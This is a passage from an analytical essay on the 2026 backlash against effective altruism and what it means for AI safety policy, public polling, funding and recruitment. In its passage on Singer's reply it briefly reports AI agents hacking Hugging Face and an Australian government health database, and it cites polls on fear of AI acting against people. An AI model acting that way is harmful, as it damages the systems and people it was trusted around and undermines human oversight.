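The officials' best argument is that slowing down would help China. If military dominance depends on advanced AI, dangerous AI might be built despite an American pause, and an authoritarian government might build it first. Longtermists should take this argument seriously, because Hilary Greaves and MacAskill themselves worried that a dictator could use AI to dominate the world permanently.

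Whether to slow down AI development depends on how much danger a slowdown removes and how much it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that China takes the lead by 20. Slowing down is then worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Most people would presumably say that everyone dying is more than ten times as bad. If a slowdown cuts the risk by only 0.02 points, a catastrophe must be more than a thousand times as bad to justify it, and people who care only about the living may well prefer to race. A strong longtermist would probably still want to slow down.

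So Americans who disagree about racing China may disagree about the facts, the value of the far future, or both. By calling the risk a hoax, Trump treated the benefit of slowing down as zero without addressing Hubinger's estimate. Michael's claim that markets and cooperation can manage the danger is more reasonable, but he would need to explain how, since Coxon blamed competition for the problem.

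Altman's request for international coordination is the most direct reply to the worry that slowing down would give China the lead. If China slowed down too, the United States could become safer without falling behind. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. He may doubt that China would keep such an agreement, and its supporters need a way to verify compliance. Amodei can also reply that he isn't soft on China, because he has criticised the administration for selling it advanced chips too freely.

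The administration also had economic reasons for its attacks. Nolan and Forlini report a concern that slower AI development could sink the stock market, which AI companies' shares had lifted. In their account, opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit wider worries about AI before Congress could pass laws to address them. If so, officials were using the movement's unpopular values to fight regulation that they would have opposed anyway.

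### Singer's reply and the months since

Peter Singer's essay of 20 October, which Jamil posted, covered both AI and foreign aid. He argued that effective altruists had been right to warn, as much as a decade earlier, that AI might not do what people wanted, and by 2026 AI agents had hacked Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. He thought the administration was out of step with the American public and accused it of attacking the movement in bad faith.

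Singer added that he isn't a doomer and believes AI can go well, which shows that someone can support AI safety work without expecting extinction. The hacks support the general warning that AI systems can act against people's wishes, but they are weaker evidence for the prediction that one will kill everybody. Singer also didn't discuss China, so he left the officials' best argument unanswered.

Amodei continued to write about the subject despite the attacks. On 30 November, in a sequel to his September essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

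### How the officials differ from the left

The administration and the left dislike some of the same things about effective altruism, such as its billionaires, its cultish reputation and its connection with Bankman-Fried. They contradict each other on most other points.

| | Critics on the left | Officials and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| The movement's politics | Conservative, because it leaves wealth and power alone | Left-wing and allied with Democrats |
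| Its effect on AI companies | Serves their interests | Holds them back |
| Warnings of extinction | Distract people from present harms | Help China |
| Concern for strangers | Too calculating to achieve justice | Disloyal to Americans |

In 2022 MIT Technology Review called effective altruism "a conservative project" that concentrates decision-making among a few technocrats. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott note in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that many critics object to its "conservative political implications". Gyauch-Lewis accused effective altruism of justifying Silicon Valley's oligarchy. Sacks, a member of the Silicon Valley elite, accused it of turning the public against AI.

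Both descriptions could be partly true, since effective altruists have helped to start AI companies and have also campaigned to restrain them. Party politics doesn't explain all of the hostility. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Like Sacks, that donor has an investment that could lose value because of regulation.

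Effective altruists therefore can't satisfy both groups. Cutting their ties with Anthropic and campaigning for strict laws would answer the left's complaint but confirm what Sacks has been saying. If they stopped supporting regulation to placate the administration, they would reinforce the left's belief that they serve the AI industry.

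## What the public thinks of effective altruism and of AI risk

Few Americans know what effective altruism is, so most of those who heard these attacks can't have had an opinion of it to change. Far more Americans worry about AI, and most want the government to regulate it. Pollsters need to ask separately about awareness of the movement, opinion of it, belief in AI risk and support for regulation, because people can fear AI without having heard of effective altruism, or admire the movement's malaria charities and think the fear absurd.

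### How many people have heard of it?

From 18 to 21 November 2022, a week after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults, "Are you familiar with effective altruism?" According to YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), 28% said yes. In a YouGov survey the following year, the figure was 22%.

Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* that the 22% figure was almost certainly wrong. Some people say yes because they recognise the words "effective" and "altruism", and others may not want to look ignorant. Rethink Priorities includes an invented term, "Globally neutral advocacy", in its own surveys, and 8% of people claim to have heard of it, compared with 5% for longtermism.

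Rethink Priorities therefore asks people who say they know the term "effective altruism" to explain it in their own words. To pass the strict check, an answer must clearly refer to someone associated with the movement or to one of its core ideas, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career. Mentioning a scandal counts, but pasting a definition from the internet doesn't. The lenient check also accepts vaguer answers.

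Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* gives a baseline for public awareness from a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. Rethink Priorities now tracks awareness in a national survey called Pulse. *Pulse 2024* covers the first round, with 4,890 adults, and *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) covers the second, with about 5,600.

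| Date of survey | Claim to have heard of effective altruism | Pass the lenient check | Pass the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

The fall in the last column may only reflect stricter checks, since Rethink Priorities suspected that its 2.6% was still too high. But there is no sign that FTX made effective altruism widely known. In the 2025 survey, 63% of adults had heard of Doctors Without Borders and 4% had heard of Open Philanthropy, while William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom were recognized about as often as a made-up person.

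These interviews ended in April 2025, six months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Awareness of effective altruism may well have grown since, particularly after the Defense Department used the term in a slogan.

### Did FTX give it a bad name?

Even in the month FTX collapsed, 41% of the adults in YouGov's survey had heard nothing about its bankruptcy, and 58% had no opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried. By early 2025, only 16% recognised the name FTX, down three points from the previous summer.

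Few people who had heard of effective altruism seem to have known it mainly for the FTX scandal. In one Rethink Priorities survey after FTX collapsed, 233 respondents had encountered the movement, and only 18 of them (8%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when explaining what it was or where they had first heard of it. This is a weak test of the damage to the movement's reputation, because someone who had read about effective altruism in 2019 and thought worse of it after the fraud would have had no reason to mention FTX in either answer.

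Pulse gives better evidence because it includes people's opinion of the movement. Among those who passed the strict check in 2025, people who knew of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among people who didn't. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the scandal may not have caused all of it. People who knew of FTX may also follow the news more closely and have seen other criticism of the movement. Jamie E, who wrote the report, also pointed out to a reader that some people may have heard of effective altruism only because of FTX, so its present admirers wouldn't necessarily turn against it if they learned of the fraud.

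Most people who know the movement still like it. In 2025, 65% to 70% of them had a positive view and 20% to 28% a negative one, depending on the check. In 2024, the figures were 51% and 38% under the strict check, and 70% and 22% under the lenient one. Jamie E and Moss found no reliable change, so these figures don't establish a recovery. One per cent of 5,600 people is 56, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

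### Approving of a description

Pollsters can get a bigger sample by describing effective altruism before asking for people's opinion of it. In 2022, YouGov described it as a philosophy of using evidence and reason to achieve "the most good possible" with the resources one has. Of those polled, 61% approved, 15% disapproved and 24% weren't sure.

Rethink Priorities gave people who hadn't heard of effective altruism a longer description of it. The description covered comparing charities by how much they achieve per dollar, and listed global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks "such as artificial intelligence" as the main causes. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively.

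People responded well to the general idea, which is hard to dislike when described this way. Neither description mentions billionaires, Bankman-Fried, or the claim that people in the far future matter more in total than everyone now alive. An equally accurate description that included all three would probably get a very different response.

Peter Singer relied on a favourable figure of this kind in the October 2026 essay that Jamil posted. Citing The Economist's article "How effective altruism conquered the world", he contrasted Trump's approval rating of −26 with the majority support that effective altruism has "among those who are familiar with its tenets". The two figures are not comparable, because Trump's rating comes from the whole country, where nearly everyone knows who he is. The support for effective altruism comes either from people who already understand it, who are a tiny and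 unusual group, or from people who have just had its tenets explained to them, who are judging the explanation.

Republicans already viewed effective altruism less favorably than Democrats did before the official campaign. In early 2025, 50% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats responded positively to Rethink Priorities' description of it. Positive views had fallen slightly since the summer of 2024 in almost every group, with larger drops among Republicans, older people and people with less education. The new administration was cutting foreign aid at the time, which may have made charities for the world's poor seem more partisan, but the survey did not test that explanation.

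### Belief in catastrophe

Far more people believe in AI risk than know about effective altruism. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on 16 September 2026, two days after Trump called the danger a hoax. Almost two-thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of those polled, 17% were almost certain it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

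Quinnipiac University asked a softer question in its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% who were concerned do not necessarily think that catastrophe is likely, because the question was only about what AI "could potentially" do, and a person who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it.

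CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is a different belief again, since such harm could include an AI agent emptying people's bank accounts.

Answers to a single question can depend heavily on its wording, so it helps to compare several. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, put together five surveys that had recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because they can go badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew Research Center got 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. (YouGov's 2022 survey used volunteers, which is another reason to distrust the 28% who said they knew effective altruism.)

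All five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive. In June 2026 Pew interviewed 3,488 adults, of whom 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Most of the rest chose a middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited people had risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. In an October survey by the polling company Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

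People can be pessimistic about AI without fearing extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. A politician trying to win votes on AI would probably do better by talking about human misuse.

### Support for regulation

Nearly all Americans think AI needs some rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. That question at least included a downside, but it left out competition with China, the officials' main argument against slowing down.

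The public is less sure about stopping AI development. Politico found that 48% thought AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause would evidently choose a slowdown if a pollster offered it. CBS likewise found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

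Polls in October had similar results. In an AP-NORC survey, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

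People seem able to believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26% of Politico's respondents thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Sacks had accused Anthropic of something similar. If distrust of AI leaders hasn't made most people dismiss their warnings, dislike of effective altruism probably won't either, since few people have heard of it.

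### Did the official campaign change anyone's mind?

The campaign clearly didn't talk most Americans out of their fears in September. It is much harder to tell whether it had a smaller effect, or even increased concern by publicizing the warnings more.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey from 18 to 21 September, the week after Trump's posts. Nobody can isolate the effect of those posts from the national total, because concern could have risen that month for many other reasons, including the warnings from Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei and the recent news of AI agents breaking into real computer systems.

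Polls could show worry rising even if the officials' attacks worked. If, hypothetically, the warnings raised the share of worried Americans by ten percentage points and the attacks lowered it by four, polls would show a rise of six points, and the attacks would seem to have failed or backfired.

Some kinds of concern may not have risen. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, a difference well within sampling error. The question was about daily life, not extinction, but the two results are comparable because the same pollster used the same wording before and after the attacks. Pew's 52% and Quinnipiac's 73% cannot be compared to show a trend, because Pew asked about excitement and Quinnipiac asked about survival.

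If Trump persuaded anyone, it was presumably his own supporters. The parties do differ, by amounts that depend on the question:

| View, and date in 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (June) | 56% | 49% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (September) | 70% | 60% |
| AI is advanced enough to justify a pause (September) | 58% | 44% |
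| The risks of AI are very serious (18–21 September) | 53% | 29% |

The table shows that most Trump voters took the possibility of catastrophe seriously in the same month that Sacks called it a hoax. The 24-point gap in the last row may not be an effect of the campaign, because "very serious" picks out people with strong feelings, and the parties may have differed by as much on that question in June. Pew had already found Democrats more worried than Republicans in its June interviews, which took place before the September attacks but after Sacks's first ones.

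A pollster could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after a burst of attacks, or by showing Trump's posts to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about AI.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

If AI ethics researchers are right that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, public concern about extinction is partly harmful. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

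Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its potential benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, which fits Quinnipiac's finding that people fear human misuse of AI more than they fear rogue agents.

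This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction makes them worry less about bias or surveillance. It is weaker evidence about the complaint that many critics make, which is about institutions. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a congressional committee can't use the same afternoon for both superintelligence and discriminatory hiring software, and a foundation can't give the same dollar twice. Reading a few headlines in an online survey is also different from seeing years of news coverage.

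Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not its source, so their results don't show whether a warning loses support when people link it to effective altruism. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same proposal for AI safety testing, attributing it at random to effective altruists, university scientists or nobody, and comparing how many people in each group supported it. They would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

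The name alone would mean nothing to most participants, so one version should also explain who effective altruists are, in their critics' words. Researchers could then tell whether the name itself does harm or only the accusations that come with it do.

The name "effective altruism" probably hadn't done much harm with the general public by early 2025. If 2% of adults knew of effective altruism and 28% of those disliked it, then about 0.6% of adults disliked it (0.02 × 0.28). Even if all of them had opposed AI regulation for that reason alone, national support would have been less than one percentage point lower. The attacks could still work on people who don't know the movement's name, by leading them to see anyone who worries about AI as a crank or a "doomer".

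Few people know of effective altruism, but in the 2025 survey awareness was higher among people with more education and larger incomes, and highest between the ages of 25 and 45. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of the movement, and graduates of top-ranked universities were more likely to know of it than other graduates. Many of the people AI safety organisations want to hire fit this description, so a bad reputation could deter potential recruits without showing up in a national poll.

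## Effects on AI safety's funding, staff and public identity

AI safety depends on a small number of donors and researchers, and their opinion of effective altruism matters more to the field than the public's. The clearest losses are financial and began in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund collapsed along with his exchange.

### What the Future Fund paid, cancelled and lost

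The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to a news summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. AI safety received a fairly small part of this. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the fund's AI safety spending at about $20 million by June and $32 million by August.

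The cancelled grants are harder to add up. On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that they probably couldn't honour their commitments. Researchers who had planned a year's work around a promised grant had to find another funder or another job. Our World in Data, a charity that publishes statistics on global problems, avoided this because its trustees had turned down a grant from the fund after due diligence and other checks, its founder told Fortune (2022).

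The bankruptcy estate then asked charities to return what they had received so that it could repay FTX's creditors. It collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *FTX examiner report*. Effective Ventures paid back all $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

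The FTX estate's lawyers decided that recovering the smallest grants would cost more than it brought in, though many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters demanding repayment. The deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, and the estate apparently never asked for an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A researcher could therefore have finished a project during the two years before the deadline without knowing whether they would have to repay the grant.

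Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, filled part of the gap. It records $753,162 in grants to help individuals affected by the fund's collapse change careers, and lists its support for organisations separately. Four small new funders committed between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in 2023, though *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* warns that some of this money may not have been additional.

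The size of the loss depends on how much the Future Fund would have gone on to spend. AI safety had received about 15% of the fund's spending by June ($20 million of $132 million). At that rate, a fund spending $100 million a year would have given AI safety $15 million a year, and one spending $1 billion would have given it $150 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates the whole field's funding in 2024 at $111 million, so the larger sum would have more than doubled it.

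But the fraud caused this loss, not the backlash. The Future Fund was giving away money that FTX didn't have, and the fund would have closed even if effective altruism's reputation hadn't suffered.

### The stake in Anthropic

FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*.

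Bankman-Fried had put $500 million into Anthropic, a company founded by people worried about AI. Anthropic had given shares in return, so it kept the money and FTX's estate could sell the shares. Charities had given nothing in return for their grants, and many had to pay them back. In 2024 the estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, roughly 19 times what it had collected from non-profits. The sale helped FTX's customers recover some of their losses.

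The estate would have made far more from the shares if it had been able to hold them longer. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported for Anthropic's public offering, 1% of the company would be worth $15 billion, nearly twice what FTX's customers lost.

### Spending since the collapse

Spending on AI safety has grown greatly since FTX collapsed. The table combines the estimates in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* with figures from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and the Long-Term Future Fund was the movement's own fund for longtermist projects.

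| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (outside estimate, narrow definition) | $46m | $64m | – | – |
| Coefficient Giving (its own figures) | – | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $33m | $41m | $35m | $64m |
| Long-Term Future Fund (all causes) | $5–6m | $5–6m | $1.2m | $0.7m recorded |

The two estimates of Coefficient Giving's spending are not comparable because the outside estimate covers research on risks from advanced AI, while the funder's also includes security and field-building, such as training new researchers. The $157 million that the funder's chief executive gave for 2025 covered only technical research. Within each row, spending rose by 38% from 2023 to 2024, doubled in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple in 2026. These figures are commitments, some of which will take years to spend.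 Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

Funding from the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The 2025 total also leaves out two funders that have no figure for that year.

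Coefficient Giving attributes its expansion to rapid AI progress, which has persuaded its staff that AI could transform the world within a few years. It also expects a large increase in funding from other philanthropists, and wants organisations to be ready to use it well. It says the main limit on what it can achieve is staff time, not money. This is strong evidence that the backlash didn't deter the field's most important donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

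### Were other donors put off?

The Long-Term Future Fund is a good place to look for signs that FTX deterred other donors, because it belonged to the effective altruism movement and got about half its 2022 income from direct public donations. Its grants collapsed, and it closed in August 2026, but the steepest fall came in 2025, more than two years after FTX's bankruptcy. Some donors surely left in disgust, as the fall in EA Funds donors after the bankruptcy suggests, but they can't explain most of the fund's decline. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied another 40% of the fund's income in 2022, had meanwhile been trying to make itself and the movement's funds less dependent on each other. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

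The decline hurt people at the start of their careers. The Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. Early-career funding is still scarce. Manifund reports that a $1 million funding round in 2026 attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, has since made well over a thousand small grants, but it relies on Coefficient Giving for much of its funding.

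New donors have kept arriving, even during the worst of the official attacks. On 14 September 2026, the day Donald Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. A month later, Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Both probably planned these commitments before Trump's posts, so it is too early to tell whether the attacks will deter donors.

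*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows that a research group can now draw on donors inside and outside the movement, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A group with several funders can survive losing one, which many Future Fund grantees could not do.

But some of the new money brings a different conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder. If an organisation avoids effective altruist funding by taking the foundation's money, people will suspect it of serving OpenAI instead of effective altruists.

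Some funders have made rules to avoid suspicions of financial conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies it will, by default, donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit from the policies its grantees recommend. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors, accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees.

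AI safety has probably lost much less money from donors deterred by the backlash than from the Future Fund's collapse, and both losses are now small compared with the field's growth. That estimate could be wrong, because financial accounts don't record people who considered giving and decided against it. Advisers to wealthy donors could improve it by recording how often clients interested in AI decide against funding AI safety because of effective altruism.

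### Recruits and researchers

AI safety has plenty of money, so a shortage of people does more harm. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If embarrassment keeps even a few experienced managers or engineers away, larger grants won't easily replace them.

The most worrying evidence about recruitment is that applications for 80,000 Hours' career advice fell in early 2023, while ChatGPT was drawing wide attention to AI. AI progress alone should have increased applications. Even allowing for an exceptional 2022, FTX probably contributed to the fall.

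Since then, nearly every sign has pointed to growth. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also gave $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

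People with distinguished careers have the most to lose from a disreputable association, so Tsimerman's involvement is some evidence that the association isn't very damaging among scientists. But we only see the people who joined, not anyone it put off. Staff growth also depends on how much funders spend, and spending has risen so fast that the field could have grown even while becoming less attractive to individual candidates.

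Many newcomers to AI safety may not think about effective altruism at all. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that AI safety has its own training programmes and that many people join because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. She thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement. She also reports that many people who work on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls would rather not be called "AI safety" either. If she is right, some of the stigma has spread from effective altruism to the field it funded.

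The geneticist Nadav Brandes said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that he at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting". He now thinks he was totally wrong, and credits the movement's pioneers with getting anyone to take the issue seriously. But he was speaking at one of the movement's conferences, which people who were still put off would be unlikely to attend.

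Few known departures from AI safety have much to do with the backlash. Jacob Coxon resigned over the AI companies' recklessness, before the September attacks on effective altruism. A commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* had promoted effective altruism to many people, but stopped after conversations with prominent members convinced them that the leaders weren't living up to its values. Someone who leaves the movement for this reason could easily carry on doing AI safety research.

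The best test would compare applications to similar training programmes, some with "effective altruism" in their publicity and some without, before and after both November 2022 and September 2026. AI progress would affect both groups, so a gap that opened after the scandal or the attacks would suggest that the name was putting people off. I suspect the backlash slowed recruitment noticeably in 2023 but has made little difference to total recruitment since. It may still greatly affect recruitment from particular groups, such as conservatives, who were rare in the movement even before Republican officials attacked it.

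### Distancing from the name

Anthropic's leaders are the best-known people to have stepped back from effective altruism. eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. Amanda Askell and Amodei's sister Daniela have also played down the company's connection with the movement.

These statements don't really explain why Anthropic's leaders distance themselves from effective altruism. Perhaps they changed their minds or never thought of themselves as members. They also had a commercial reason to avoid the label, since customers might associate it with Bankman-Fried. The Defense Department later used it as an insult.

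Brief denials of a connection to effective altruism work badly because the Amodeis' ties to Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy are easy to look up. A reader who learns of these ties after hearing a denial may start to doubt what Anthropic's leaders say about the safety of their models. The leaders could avoid this by saying which ideas they took from effective altruism, which they reject, and who their friends are.

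Organisations have changed their names too. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor is called the Transformative AI Fund. The Center for Emerging Risk Research became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic. The new names make it harder for a newcomer to tell which funders grew out of effective altruism. Organisations change their names for many reasons, though, so the changes don't prove embarrassment about the connection.

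People often call themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning they share many of the movement's ideas but don't claim membership. A commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* suspected that some use the label to protect their image, and others because they feel betrayed by leaders who ignored or missed warnings about FTX. *On owning our EA affiliation* reports that people fear others won't take them seriously, or even talk to them, if they identify with EA. hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, worries that the community has become more ideological and less interested in the truth.

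These reasons call for different responses. Better publicity might help someone who fears an awkward conversation, but it would not help someone who thinks the leaders behaved badly, and it might make things worse if it seemed like a substitute for reform.

A looser connection with effective altruism has advantages for AI safety. People who fear cyberattacks, or who want their children to live to adulthood, can join without having a view on shrimp welfare or the value of the far future. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) makes a similar point about ideas in general, writing that he can recommend the philosopher Quine to anyone but can't guarantee that a group of Quine's admirers will be professional or safe to be around.

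The main drawback of hiding the effective altruism label is a loss of candour. If a researcher, the researcher's funder and the official they advise all met through effective altruism and none of them mentions it, outsiders can't judge how independent the advice is. Critics made this complaint about the fellows in Congress, and hiding the label makes it more justified. Colleagues may also find it harder to debate their shared assumptions openly if they prefer not to admit they hold them.

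Fear for the field's image could also make funders more cautious about what their grantees say. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. The fund's organisers don't want to work with anyone who spreads messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Refusing to fund advocates of violence is right. The rule against inflaming debate is riskier, because a blunt and accurate warning that AI could kill everyone will inflame some people too, and applicants can't be sure where the fund will draw the line.

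Effective altruism may lose more from the separation than AI safety does. Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health has received much more money for many years. That is true of past funding, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, about the same as its enlarged commitment to GiveWell's health programmes. If AI safety researchers stop calling themselves effective altruists, the movement will be funding a field that gives it little credit but still brings it much of the hostility.

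### The argument over silence

In the autumn of 2026, effective altruists began to argue about whether they should defend themselves. Olvera complained on 8 October that much of the movement was staying silent while the administration and the media singled it out. She thought the public was therefore judging effective altruism by its loudest minority, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%. After many conversations, she suspected that more of this group thought the chance was smaller and were exaggerating their certainty to make people act.

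That is a serious accusation, and private conversations are weak evidence for it. But she is right that silence leaves a movement's opponents and most extreme members to describe it. *On owning our EA affiliation* treats this as a free-rider problem. Each member can benefit from the movement's money, training and contacts while leaving others to defend it, but if everyone does this, no one defends it.

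This is more likely because the movement has no leader or official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks that is good, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Jamil posted Peter Singer's reply to the White House more than a month after the Defense Department's slogan. Five days later, Masley was still urging more people to explain the ideas in public.

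Keeping quiet about ties to effective altruism can also be sensible. If someone who studies cyberattacks on power stations announces that they are an effective altruist, officials may find it easier to dismiss the research as ideology. Researchers who joined AI safety for other reasons have no affiliation to defend. Critics such as Williams, who wants humanists to lead the resistance to AI companies, would be unlikely to welcome a campaign that tied AI safety more closely to effective altruism.

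A researcher can refuse to act as a spokesperson for effective altruism and still answer honestly when asked about it. *On owning our EA affiliation* recommends little more than this. It acknowledges that some people have good reasons for discretion, and says the others should be open about their affiliation without advertising it.

In September, Nolan and Forlini wondered whether branding effective altruism an enemy of America would neutralise it or give it its biggest platform yet. Robinson, who heads the movement's central organisation, sees an opportunity to explain the movement while people are curious about it, and said "We're on an up right now", pointing to attendance at the movement's New York conference in mid-October. But someone in that role would be expected to sound cheerful, and conference-goers are among the movement's most committed supporters. Figures for newsletter subscriptions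 and new pledges since September would be better evidence, since similar figures revealed the decline after FTX.

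## Effects on AI law, government access and alliances

The backlash could harm AI safety even while donations and staff numbers grow, because companies will take some precautions only if a law or a customer requires them. But an attack on effective altruism affects a law or a contract only if it reaches the people who decide and changes their decision. Whether it changed their decision is hard to check, since politicians usually have several reasons for what they do and don't always give the real ones.

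### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The plans would have had to address "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

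Some investors and developers called the bill the work of doomers and effective altruists. One of its sponsors was the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. In July 2024, Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had helped found Gray Swan, a company that might profit from selling safety checks, and he then gave up his stake.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He didn't mention effective altruism in his veto message. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size, regardless of how people used them, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which suggests he didn't see the danger as a cult's fantasy.

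Newsom had many other reasons to veto the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Marc Andreessen's firm and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt universities and open-source developers. Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

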